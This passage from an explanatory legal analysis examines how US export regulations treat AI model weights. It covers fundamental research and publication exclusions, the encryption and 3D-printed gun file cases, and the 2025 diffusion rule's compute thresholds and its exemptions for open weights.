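BIS regards this as the same scope as the 1985 presidential directive, in simpler words. The proposed version covered only "technology", and 32 commenters objected, some arguing that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as natural language. BIS added "software", so the exclusion can cover weights whether they are classed as technology or software. BIS also dropped a proposed condition that researchers be free to publish without delay, after a commenter pointed out that papers often come out late for reasons unrelated to their content. A laboratory that spends three months testing a model before its planned release therefore does not lose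 the exclusion merely because of the delay.

Whether research counts as fundamental depends on whether somebody can stop its release. Section 734.8 allows a sponsor to review a paper solely to remove secrets that the sponsor gave the researchers, or to protect patent rights if the patent review delays publication only temporarily. It also permits reviews under the systems of federal agencies and federally funded research centres. But BIS no longer treats the research as fundamental if the sponsor may use the review to decide whether to keep the new results as trade secrets, even if it could keep them secret only with the researcher's voluntary cooperation.

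A decision to withhold results does not affect past exports, but it may create a licence requirement for future ones. The results can qualify as fundamental research again once all the restrictions end.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not necessarily all of its inputs. If a company lends a university its private weights for an experiment and can forbid the university to publish them, the transfer to the university is subject to the EAR. A new model that the university trains may qualify for the exclusion even though the borrowed one does not.

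### A university project

Suppose a university group in Michigan is training a model to predict the properties of new materials. A public grant pays for the work and places no limits on publication. The group includes a doctoral student from China and a partner laboratory in Munich, and it plans to post the weights with its paper.

The group can give the student and the Munich laboratory the unfinished weights without a licence because the weights arise during fundamental research and the researchers are free to publish them. This holds even if BIS has by then created a strict new control on weights. The group also needs no licence to share them with a visiting expert from China. BIS advises scientists to assume that such a visitor will be questioned at home about anything of military value, but it does not require a licence for that reason.

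A company then offers the group money and some unpublished software, but wants 60 days to check the paper for details of the software. If the group may publish everything else, its own weights still qualify. The software is an input, so the company must check whether it may share the software with the group's foreign members.

If the company instead demands the right to keep the finished weights, and the university agrees, the weights become subject to the EAR. BIS presumes that research at an accredited US institution is fundamental, but a restriction of this kind overcomes the presumption. Universities have procedures for such projects. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, for example, requires the university's export control team to review any research that is not fundamental, to see whether it would produce something on the control list.

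Defence Department funding could come with different terms. In one of BIS's examples, the department has 90 days to review papers and must approve any foreign nationals on the project. Researchers who follow those terms do not violate the EAR. If they break the terms by sharing results as fundamental research, they can face penalties under the EAR, including criminal ones, as well as penalties for breach of contract. The EAR do not enforce the contract's limits on publication, though other laws may.

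### A company project

Suppose a company in Seattle with engineers in London is training a model and hopes to publish the weights. Its executives will decide whether to release them after safety tests, and the company will never publish its training data or methods.

During training, the weights are not fundamental research, because the executives may decide not to publish them. If weights count as technology, the company releases technology to a foreign person when a British engineer in London opens them on the Seattle server. BIS requires the same authorisation for this access as for sending the technology to the United Kingdom. The company ordinarily needs no licence today, because the control list has no entry for weights. A new entry could immediately change that for the London office, but would not affect the Michigan group.

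The weights may fall outside the EAR once the executives approve their release. BIS considered a laser researcher in a corporate laboratory who had cleared her company's review but not yet published. If she was free to publish everything she meant to share, and intended to publish it, the information was not subject to the EAR. By this reasoning, the Seattle company could share its approved weights abroad in the weeks before the upload.

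The secret training methods are a problem for this argument because BIS also wrote that research is not fundamental when a laboratory restricts publication of its results or methods. Taken literally, this would disqualify most commercial open-weight models, whose developers usually withhold much of their data and training technique. When the government restricts part of a project it funds, or researchers withhold something for security reasons, only the withheld part becomes subject to the EAR. BIS makes no such allowance for what it calls "proprietary research".

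Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Seattle weights qualify in those last weeks, and the company would be wise to assume they do not. Uploading the weights ends the doubt, because section 734.7 has no condition about how the developer made them or what else it keeps secret.

### What stays controlled after publication

The Seattle company has now posted its weights under a permissive licence, but its training methods are still subject to the EAR. If an engineer explains those methods privately to a foreign company, the explanation can be an export, even though anyone can download the model.

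Export controls also still cover private changes to a published model. BIS gives the example of a manufacturer that adapts a civilian aircraft switch for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its lighter classification, while the extra technology for the military version gets a stricter one. A defence contractor that retrains a published model for military work and keeps the result private is in a similar position. The original weights remain outside the EAR, but the exclusion for published material does not extend to the new file or the method of producing it.

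Neither exclusion ever covers equipment or other physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a British and American university project on the Marburg virus. The researchers may exchange their methods and results freely, but they need a licence to send virus samples to Britain. In AI, advanced chips are the equivalent of the samples. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS gave data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. They need the licence even if the chips only run a published model.

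The EAR generally do not control services as such, so an American consultant may teach a foreign company to use a published model if the teaching reveals no controlled technology. Exceptions include limits on helping weapons programmes and on working for people whom BIS has barred from exporting or receiving exports. General Prohibition 10 also forbids servicing an item that is subject to the EAR when a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a company has smuggled advanced chips into China, an American who knowingly services those chips so that the company can run an open-weight model may break this rule, even though the company was free to download the model.

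## Has the government ever controlled published material anyway?

The government has controlled published material twice, and section 734.7 of the EAR still contains both exceptions. Paragraph (b) covers encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and paragraph (c) covers computer files for making guns. In both cases, officials required a licence to post certain files online, and would-be publishers sued, arguing that the files were speech.

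### The book and the diskette

US officials feared that strong encryption would stop them from reading the foreign communications they intercepted for intelligence. Until late 1996, the State Department therefore controlled cryptographic software under the ITAR, on the same list as tanks and body armour. The ITAR exempted information in the public domain, but the Department applied that exemption only to "technical data" and did not count cryptographic software as technical data, so publishing an encryption program did not free it from control.

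In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. The Department said it did not. A week later, Karn asked about a diskette holding the same code. The Department classed the diskette as a defence article, so he needed a licence to export it. Karn appealed twice within the Department, lost both times, and sued.

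In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. Judge Charles Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, bars courts from reviewing which items the government treats as defence articles. The Act does not bar constitutional claims, so he also considered the First Amendment claim.

Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code is speech, and applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content if it has the constitutional power to do so, serves an important interest, and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Richey found that officials controlled the diskette because it would help foreign targets hide their messages, not because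 they disliked any idea on it.

Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same methods from the internet or from the book. Richey declined to examine this objection because he regarded it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because a reader of the book has to type in or scan the code before using it. Karn conceded that this takes more time and effort.

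Richey did not decide whether source code is speech or whether the government could have controlled the book. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls.

### Commerce withdraws the exclusion for encryption

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control over exports of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's export rules, the EAR, already excluded published software, so the move could have ended export controls on every encryption program on a public website. To prevent that, Commerce made encryption software ineligible for the exclusions for published material and fundamental research. It also widened the definition of "export" to include posting encryption software on any website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions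 to keep them out.

Printed source code stayed outside the EAR, although Commerce reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still opens with the government's reason for singling out encryption. The agency controls this software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any informational or theoretical value it may have.

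### Bernstein's challenge

By then Daniel Bernstein had been fighting the State Department for years. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around such a function. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one.

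Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle as an academic paper, as source code, or as instructions in English. The Department said he needed one for each. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. She first held that source code is speech. In December 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. In 1997 she reached the same result on the Commerce Department's replacement rules and ordered the department not to enforce them, but that order was on hold while the government appealed.

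On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) has three main steps:

1. **Expression.** Cryptographers write source code to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians write equations, so a licensing rule for source code bears directly on scientific expression.
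2. **Discretion.** Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no more specific standard to follow.
3. **Procedure.** Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court. The Supreme Court had required both a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge for any scheme that licenses speech.

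The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, and that programmers also write source code for people to read. She added that expression keeps its protection even if it has some functional use. For example, she said, computers would soon respond to spoken commands, but that would not entitle officials to require licenses for speaking.

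Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it is more like handing over a tool than making a speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down on their face. Even Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, saw merit in Nelson's point about function and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

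Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, which, like model weights, people can hardly read. Courts may allow a prior restraint if publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do this, so the panel did not have to decide how grave a danger would justify requiring a licence.

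The decision lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and its order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion. The larger group never ruled. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the government eventually allowed Bernstein to post his paper and code. Other courts have cited the opinion widely, but it binds none of them. Rozenshtein reads it as supporting only the modest proposition that code can be speech.

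### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. Karn had faced the same distinction between print and electronic copies under the ITAR.

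In *Junger v. Daley*, the trial judge held that encryption source code is too functional for the First Amendment to protect. The Sixth Circuit reversed on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He concluded that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

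Martin held that the code's function matters at a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The government must then show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially. He wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the record did not show whether it did here. The Commerce Department had meanwhile changed its rules, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

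The Sixth Circuit's opinion, unlike the Bernstein panel's, was not withdrawn, and it remains the strongest appellate precedent from the encryption dispute. The court held that the First Amendment covers source code but left open the harder question of when the government may restrict it anyway. None of the three lawsuits produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether officials could require a licence to publish encryption code.

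### From a licence to an e-mail

While Junger's appeal was pending, Commerce announced a rule change in the Federal Register (2000), the government's daily journal of rules. Partly to accommodate open-source development, it stopped requiring licences to export publicly available encryption source code, provided the developer charged no fee or royalty for commercial products made with it. Commerce later extended this treatment to all public encryption source code and the matching object code. The code was still subject to the EAR, but anyone could export it under a licence exception after notifying the government. *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, guidance from the 2000s, gave publishers step-by-step instructions for that notice.

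Commercial pressure and diplomacy probably contributed to the rule change of January 2000, along with the lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, says that his case changed the regulations, and the timing fits. But the same rule also carried out an international agreement to loosen controls on mass-market encryption products, which none of the three plaintiffs was selling.

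BIS has since gone further and put most public encryption source code outside the EAR altogether. Paragraph (b) of section 734.7 gives little hint of this if read alone. It keeps published encryption software under the EAR, apart from object code whose source code qualifies under section 742.15(b). The release of the source code itself is in section 742.15(b). Together the two provisions work as follows:

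- **Public source code with standard cryptography** is not subject to the EAR, and the publisher has to do nothing. A developer may even charge royalties on products built with the code.
- **Public source code with non-standard cryptography**, roughly meaning proprietary or unpublished methods, is outside the EAR if the publisher sends an e-mail. The message goes to BIS and to an official called the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, and gives the code's web address or includes a copy. A publisher who gave an address must write again if the address changes, but not for each update. One who sent a copy must send a new copy whenever the cryptographic functions change.
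- **Public object code** follows its source code. If the source code qualifies, the object code is outside the EAR as well.
- **Private encryption software** on the control list needs a licence for every country except Canada, unless a licence exception applies. For most products one does.

A free phone app with secret source code fits none of the first three categories. According to *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its developer can take it outside the regulations by first classifying it as a mass-market product and then making it free to download. The same guidance still describes the e-mail notice that BIS used to require for all public source code. BIS has since narrowed that requirement, and the Linux Foundation's guide for open-source developers, *Non-Standard Cryptography*, explains that standard cryptography now needs no notice.

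Section 742.15(b) releases non-standard source code only "subject to" the notification requirement, so a publisher who never sends the e-mail cannot safely assume that the code is outside the EAR. But BIS does not have to approve anything, and the publisher does not have to wait for a reply.

### Defense Distributed and the printable gun

Defense Distributed promotes access to guns by giving away files for making them. From 2012 it posted designs online for anyone to download, including one for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It later prepared files for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle in metal. The other parts attach to the lower receiver, which is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm. Americans may make one for their own use without a serial number, but this used to take tools and some machining skill. The files automate most of the work on a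 3D printer or a computer-controlled mill.

On 8 May 2013, the State Department asked Defense Distributed to take down files it had posted online, because posting them might amount to exporting weapons data without approval. The group complied and applied for a ruling on each file. The Department took about two years to answer. Lawfare reports that the Department found six of the original files, along with several new ones, subject to the ITAR. It restricted the files containing instructions for making the part on the group's milling machine, but not exports of the machine itself or the user manual.

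In 2015, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015), the judge refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from requiring approval until the case was over.

In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the denial of an injunction. Judge Eugene Davis reasoned that denying it would deprive the plaintiffs of their rights only temporarily if they later won, whereas granting it would leave every file posted in the meantime on foreign websites permanently, even if the government later won.

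The plaintiffs called this absurd, since outsiders were already sharing the original files on sites such as The Pirate Bay. Davis replied that the plaintiffs also wanted to post files that were not yet online. Small arms might be common worldwide, he wrote, but the ability to make untraceable ones with almost no skill was not yet widespread. He took no position on whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the approval requirement was a prior restraint.

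Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, would have answered all three. She wrote that in nearly forty years the State Department had never before enforced its rules against an internet posting. In her view, the Department was restricting the files because of their content and imposing a prior restraint, and the majority had relied on a bare appeal to national security instead of analysis. CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*, a copy of the docket, shows that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

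In 2018 the State Department reversed its position, settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish. A group of states sued, and a federal court in Washington State blocked the arrangement.

### The 2020 transfer to the EAR

During that dispute, the government was moving most non-military guns from the ITAR to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) gives two reasons for the move, which are that such guns are widely sold in shops and that they have no inherently military function. The technology for making them moved too, which raised the same problem Commerce had faced with encryption in 1996. Under the EAR, unlike the ITAR, posting a file would have been enough to free it from control. BIS therefore added paragraph (c) to section 734.7.

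Washington State, 21 other states and the District of Columbia sued again on 23 January 2020, the day the new rules appeared. The Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published* reports two of their arguments: that the government had not assessed the effect on world peace and national security as the law required, and that people could easily get around the limits on posting. A court ordered the government to keep the gun files under the ITAR while the case continued.

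The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 27 April 2021, as the law firm Thompson Hine describes in *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021). The court held that Congress had barred judicial review of the transfer, much as Judge Richey had held when Karn challenged the listing of his diskette. The ruling took effect on 26 May. Under a notice then published in the Federal Register (2021), anyone who needed a licence for files covered by paragraph (c) had to apply to Commerce.

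### Why paragraph (c) is so narrow

A file stays under the EAR after publication only if it meets every part of paragraph (c). It must be software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, of a kind on the control list. Someone must have made it available by posting it on the internet. And it must be in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code, that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. (AMF is a file format for 3D printing, and G-code is a list of movements for a machine to carry out.)

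The rule covers only files that are ready for a machine, so it controls working tools but leaves explanations free. BIS wrote in 2020 that people remain free to communicate ideas about the controlled software and technology. A gunsmith can publish a book of drawings or teach an open class without a licence. Someone working from the drawings still has to supply skill and labour, as the reader of *Applied Cryptography* had to type in the code. A file that a printer can use at once removes that work, which is the danger Davis had identified.

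BIS limited the rule to internet posting partly because anyone in the world can download a posted file anonymously, and nobody can retrieve the copies. BIS also had little reason to mention private transfers abroad, since an unpublished gun file is already subject to the EAR. It does not regulate transfers between US persons inside the United States.

The states' complaint about evasion has some merit. A design that the user must first convert into machine instructions may not be "ready for insertion", even if free software can do this in a minute. The rule's list of formats begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and BIS could argue that a file one click away from printing is ready enough. But each broader reading would bring the rule closer to controlling designs in general, and so to the free speech objections that the narrow wording was meant to avoid.

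### How the two exceptions compare

| | Encryption, late 1996 to January 2000 | Encryption now | Gun files since May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Making encryption software available electronically to people abroad, including online | Publishing source code with non-standard cryptography | Posting a file online that is ready for a machine to make a gun, frame or receiver |
| **Duty** | Get a licence first | Send an e-mail | Get a licence first |
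| **What stays free** | Printed source code | All other public source code, and object code that matches it | Ideas, printed plans and files not ready for a machine |

The two licence requirements differ most in how closely their scope matches the danger. Commerce justified the 1990s rules by what encryption software does, but applied them to electronic source code in general, including the incomplete Snuffle. Paragraph (c) makes function part of the test, so it does not cover a design that no machine can use yet. This narrower test gives a challenger less to attack, but Bernstein's objection still applies, because anyone with a covered file must ask an official for permission before posting it.

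Both exceptions also show that the executive branch can narrow the publication exclusion without a new law from Congress. Clinton's order and a Commerce rule did so in 1996, and a BIS rule did so in 2020. BIS can loosen an exception just as easily, as it did when it replaced the encryption licence requirement with a notice requirement.

The evidence on whether the files spread anyway is mixed. Karn maintained that the methods on his diskette were already available abroad, and the government won without having to disprove it. The evidence is clearer for the Liberator. According to Jones's dissent, people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times", and copies stayed online after Defense Distributed removed its own.

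A licence requirement can evidently hold back a file that has not yet been released, if its publisher is known and obeys the law. Defense Distributed posted nothing new while it waited for approval, and it had been waiting for more than three years by the time of the Fifth Circuit's decision. Junger kept his programs off his website while he sued. Neither case shows how long someone else would take to produce an equivalent file, or how many publishers would post anonymously.

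The Supreme Court has not ruled on either exception. The closest recent case is a dispute over state law. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give computer code for printing firearms to anyone without a gun manufacturer's licence, according to the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed challenged that law too. The Third Circuit ruled against the group on 12 February in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the group had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

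In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. It wants the Court to decide whether code that communicates something is covered "without more", or only if the publisher can show further signs of expression. An answer would settle how much a publisher has to prove before a court treats a file as speech. Richey assumed in 1996 that code was speech, and Davis declined to decide the question twenty years later. The answer would still leave open whether paragraph (c) is valid, because New Jersey's law is a criminal ban and not an export licence.

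## Why did the 2025 diffusion rule leave out open weights?

The exceptions for encryption and gun files show that BIS can keep published material under the EAR by amending section 734.7. It had a good opportunity to do the same for AI in January 2025, when it wrote its first control list entry for model weights, but the entry covered only closed weights.

The entry was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the *diffusion rule*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. "Diffusion" here means the spread of advanced AI between countries.

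### What the rule controlled

Most of the rule dealt with chips. BIS had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the rule required a licence to send them anywhere. Companies from 18 US partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could still buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Most other countries received a quota for 2025 to 2027.

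BIS controlled weights as well because they are harder to reconstruct than a model's architecture and supporting code, which are often public. Training the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so BIS expected that a country that could get neither the chips nor the weights would not have the model. It added that someone who holds the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, such as those that stop it from helping to make a chemical weapon.

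BIS identified the most advanced models by their *training operations*, the number of calculations used to train a model. It reasoned that, for a given design, more computation generally produces a better model. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. BIS thought controlling models below the threshold would be ineffective because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

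A technical note to the entry gives a method for counting operations. In a simple model with N weights, each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion pieces of text uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the text would put it above the threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁶. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) counts towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data does not.

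The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well over the threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is rougher, is 3.8 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold.

Under the entry, ECCN 4E091, an exporter needed a licence to send the weights it covered to any country. BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 partners. A company from inside that group could receive the weights under a licence exception, even in most other countries, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It also had to store the weights securely, for example by keeping them on machines that no other organisation used and by limiting how fast data could leave those machines so that nobody could gradually copy the weights.

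Under these terms, a Californian developer could have sent its weights to a French bank in Paris, or to the same bank's secure data centre in Brazil, without applying to BIS. Sending them to a Polish bank would have required a licence, which BIS would probably have refused, even though Poland is a NATO member.

BIS also covered weights trained abroad, through a new foreign direct product rule. It reasoned that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. Closed weights that met the entry's description were subject to the EAR if a foreign data centre had produced them with specified chips or servers that were also subject to the EAR. If the Polish bank had trained such a model in Warsaw on those chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company, even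 if it had first fine-tuned the model on other equipment.

The rule was less strict in two other respects. A laboratory based in the United States or a partner country did not need a licence to show its weights to permanent employees of other nationalities. BIS also put no new restriction on hosted access, so a customer in Warsaw could have kept using the Californian model over the internet. BIS wanted to control where copies of the weights were held while letting people around the world use the models.

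### Why BIS spared open weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for leaving open weights out. It mentioned its general practice of not requiring a licence for them, and then made two factual claims about the models available in January 2025:

- BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- The best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Their developers had used less computing power, and closed developers had private methods that got better results from the same amount of it.

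If the first claim was right, leaving out open weights made no practical difference at the time, because the entry would not have covered any known open model even if it had applied to published weights. But a single release could make both claims false.

BIS also determined that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study how to make models safer and how to defend against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that needed expertise the leading AI developers lacked, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications were built this way. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers. The most advanced closed weights, by contrast, were available only to their developer, those who negotiated access, and anyone who stole them.

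These are reasonable examples, but BIS did not try to measure either side of the balance. It also described dangers of closed weights that apply equally to open ones. BIS feared that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could have its full capabilities permanently, and that even one diversion would make further copying hard to stop. A developer that posts its weights makes both possible at once. In the wrong hands, an open model is at least as dangerous as an equally capable closed one, so BIS's case for treating them differently depended heavily on open models being weaker.

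BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks of open weights and to consider what to do if they grew. But the regulations did not make the exemption for published weights depend on those risks. The exemption had no expiry date and no upper limit on training operations, so it would still have applied after an open model passed the threshold.

### The study BIS relied on

BIS cited a July 2024 study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, for both its general practice and its promise to monitor. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the Commerce Department, wrote it under an October 2023 executive order from President Biden. The study covered models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

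NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. It also held two public events and consulted experts in policy and technology. It based its findings largely on this feedback, so it was mainly weighing arguments and existing evidence.

NTIA judged open models by their *marginal risk*, the risk that making the weights widely available adds to the risk from existing technologies, including closed models. For example, if an open model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, its marginal risk depends on how much it adds to what someone could already learn from a library or a closed chatbot. NTIA used the test to avoid recommending stricter rules for open models than for other systems that pose a similar risk.

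Open weights do add some risk by this measure. Users can train the safeguards out of an open model and pass the altered copy on. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, but NTIA found that open models have far fewer safeguards overall. The developer of an open model also cannot take the model back or see how people use it. The French company Mistral, for instance, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

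The same features have benefits. Users can adapt an open model to their own language, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to do three things:

1. **Collect evidence** through research, audits and disclosures, and set thresholds that would signal a growing risk.
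2. **Evaluate the evidence**, including how long open models take to acquire capabilities that first appear in closed ones.
3. **Act if necessary**, for example by restricting access to models.

NTIA admitted that, under this approach, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. If the model is open, that is too late to contain it. Measuring the delay between closed and open models would help, because the government can learn from a closed model what open models may soon be able to do. But this gives no warning if the first model with the capability is open.

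The NTIA study had found the evidence inconclusive, but six months later BIS announced that the benefits outweighed the risks. BIS also did not adopt any of the thresholds that NTIA had suggested developing.

### What the EAR already required, and what BIS chose

Section 734.7 already excluded published weights from the EAR, so no entry on the Commerce Control List applied to them. The first sentence of Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 therefore changed nothing by exempting published weights "in accordance with § 734.7".

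However, leaving section 734.7 unchanged was a policy choice, and BIS presented it as one. The agency wrote that it was "not today imposing controls" on open-weight models, which suggests that it thought it could impose them. None of the reasons it gave concerned the First Amendment.

BIS repeated the exemption in its security guidelines for foreign data centres. These set out how companies must guard their weights against theft, but BIS added that nothing in the guidelines prevented the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code.

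BIS then added two exemptions that section 734.7 did not require. Both applied to private weights and depended on what other people had published. Weights covered by either exemption remained subject to the EAR and its controls on particular destinations, users and uses.

| Weights | Status under the diffusion rule | Source of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Not subject to the EAR | Section 734.7, which BIS left unchanged |
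| Private, made by training a published model a little further | Subject to the EAR, but exempt from ECCN 4E091 | Note 1, by BIS's choice |
| Private, trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model | Subject to the EAR, but exempt from ECCN 4E091 | Note 2, by BIS's choice |
| Other private weights trained with 10²⁶ or more operations | Subject to the EAR and covered by ECCN 4E091 | None |

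### Note 1: further training of a published model

Section 734.7 does not cover a private, retrained version of a published model. BIS recognised that people often have good reasons to train open models further, and Note 1 exempted the new weights if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was the higher of two numbers:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations
- 25 per cent of the *matching figure*, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one

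(The term "matching figure" is not in the rule, which defines the number in Note 2.)

BIS gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵ in its introduction to the rule, but the text of the entry is binding. The entry's number, 2.5 × 10²⁵, also fits the threshold better because it is exactly 25 per cent of 10²⁶. The fixed number therefore sets the limit until the matching figure reaches 10²⁶, and the percentage sets it from then on. With the introduction's number, the change would have come at 8 × 10²⁵.

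Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the matching figure is the same. A company in Ohio downloads the model and privately trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the entry's threshold, but Note 1 exempts the new weights because the extra training is within the limit. If the extra training had taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, Note 1 would not apply, and the company would need a licence or a licence exception to send the weights abroad.

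### Note 2: closed models that an open model has overtaken

Note 2 exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful open-weight model, regardless of who made it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that if everyone can download a powerful model, nobody who wants to misuse AI has a reason to steal or divert a weaker one. This extended the old argument that it is futile to control what is already freely available to weights that were still private.

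One company's release could therefore remove the controls on another company's closed weights. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If a rival had published a model so capable that matching it would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Note 2 would have removed Grok-3's weights from the entry, even if xAI had kept them private. The rival could have been a foreign company, such as one in Beijing, because the definition of "published" does not depend on the publisher's nationality.

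The two notes would have worked together as follows:

| Matching figure | Extra training allowed by Note 1 | Closed models exempted by Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | None that the entry would otherwise cover |
| 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | None that the entry would otherwise cover |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Those trained with fewer than 4 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Those trained with fewer than 10²⁷ operations |

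The matching figure would have been hard to work out. It is an estimate of how many operations the most efficient published methods would take to equal the best published model, as measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. This could differ from the number of operations the open model's developer used. If the developer had kept a more efficient method secret, the matching figure would be higher than the developer's total, and Note 2 would exempt more closed models.

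For help with this, exporters could rely on any published guidance from BIS, or any published technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model. BIS also specified that the matching figure should not fall as training methods improved. This made the exemption more predictable, but it also meant that the exemption could grow and would not shrink because of better training methods.

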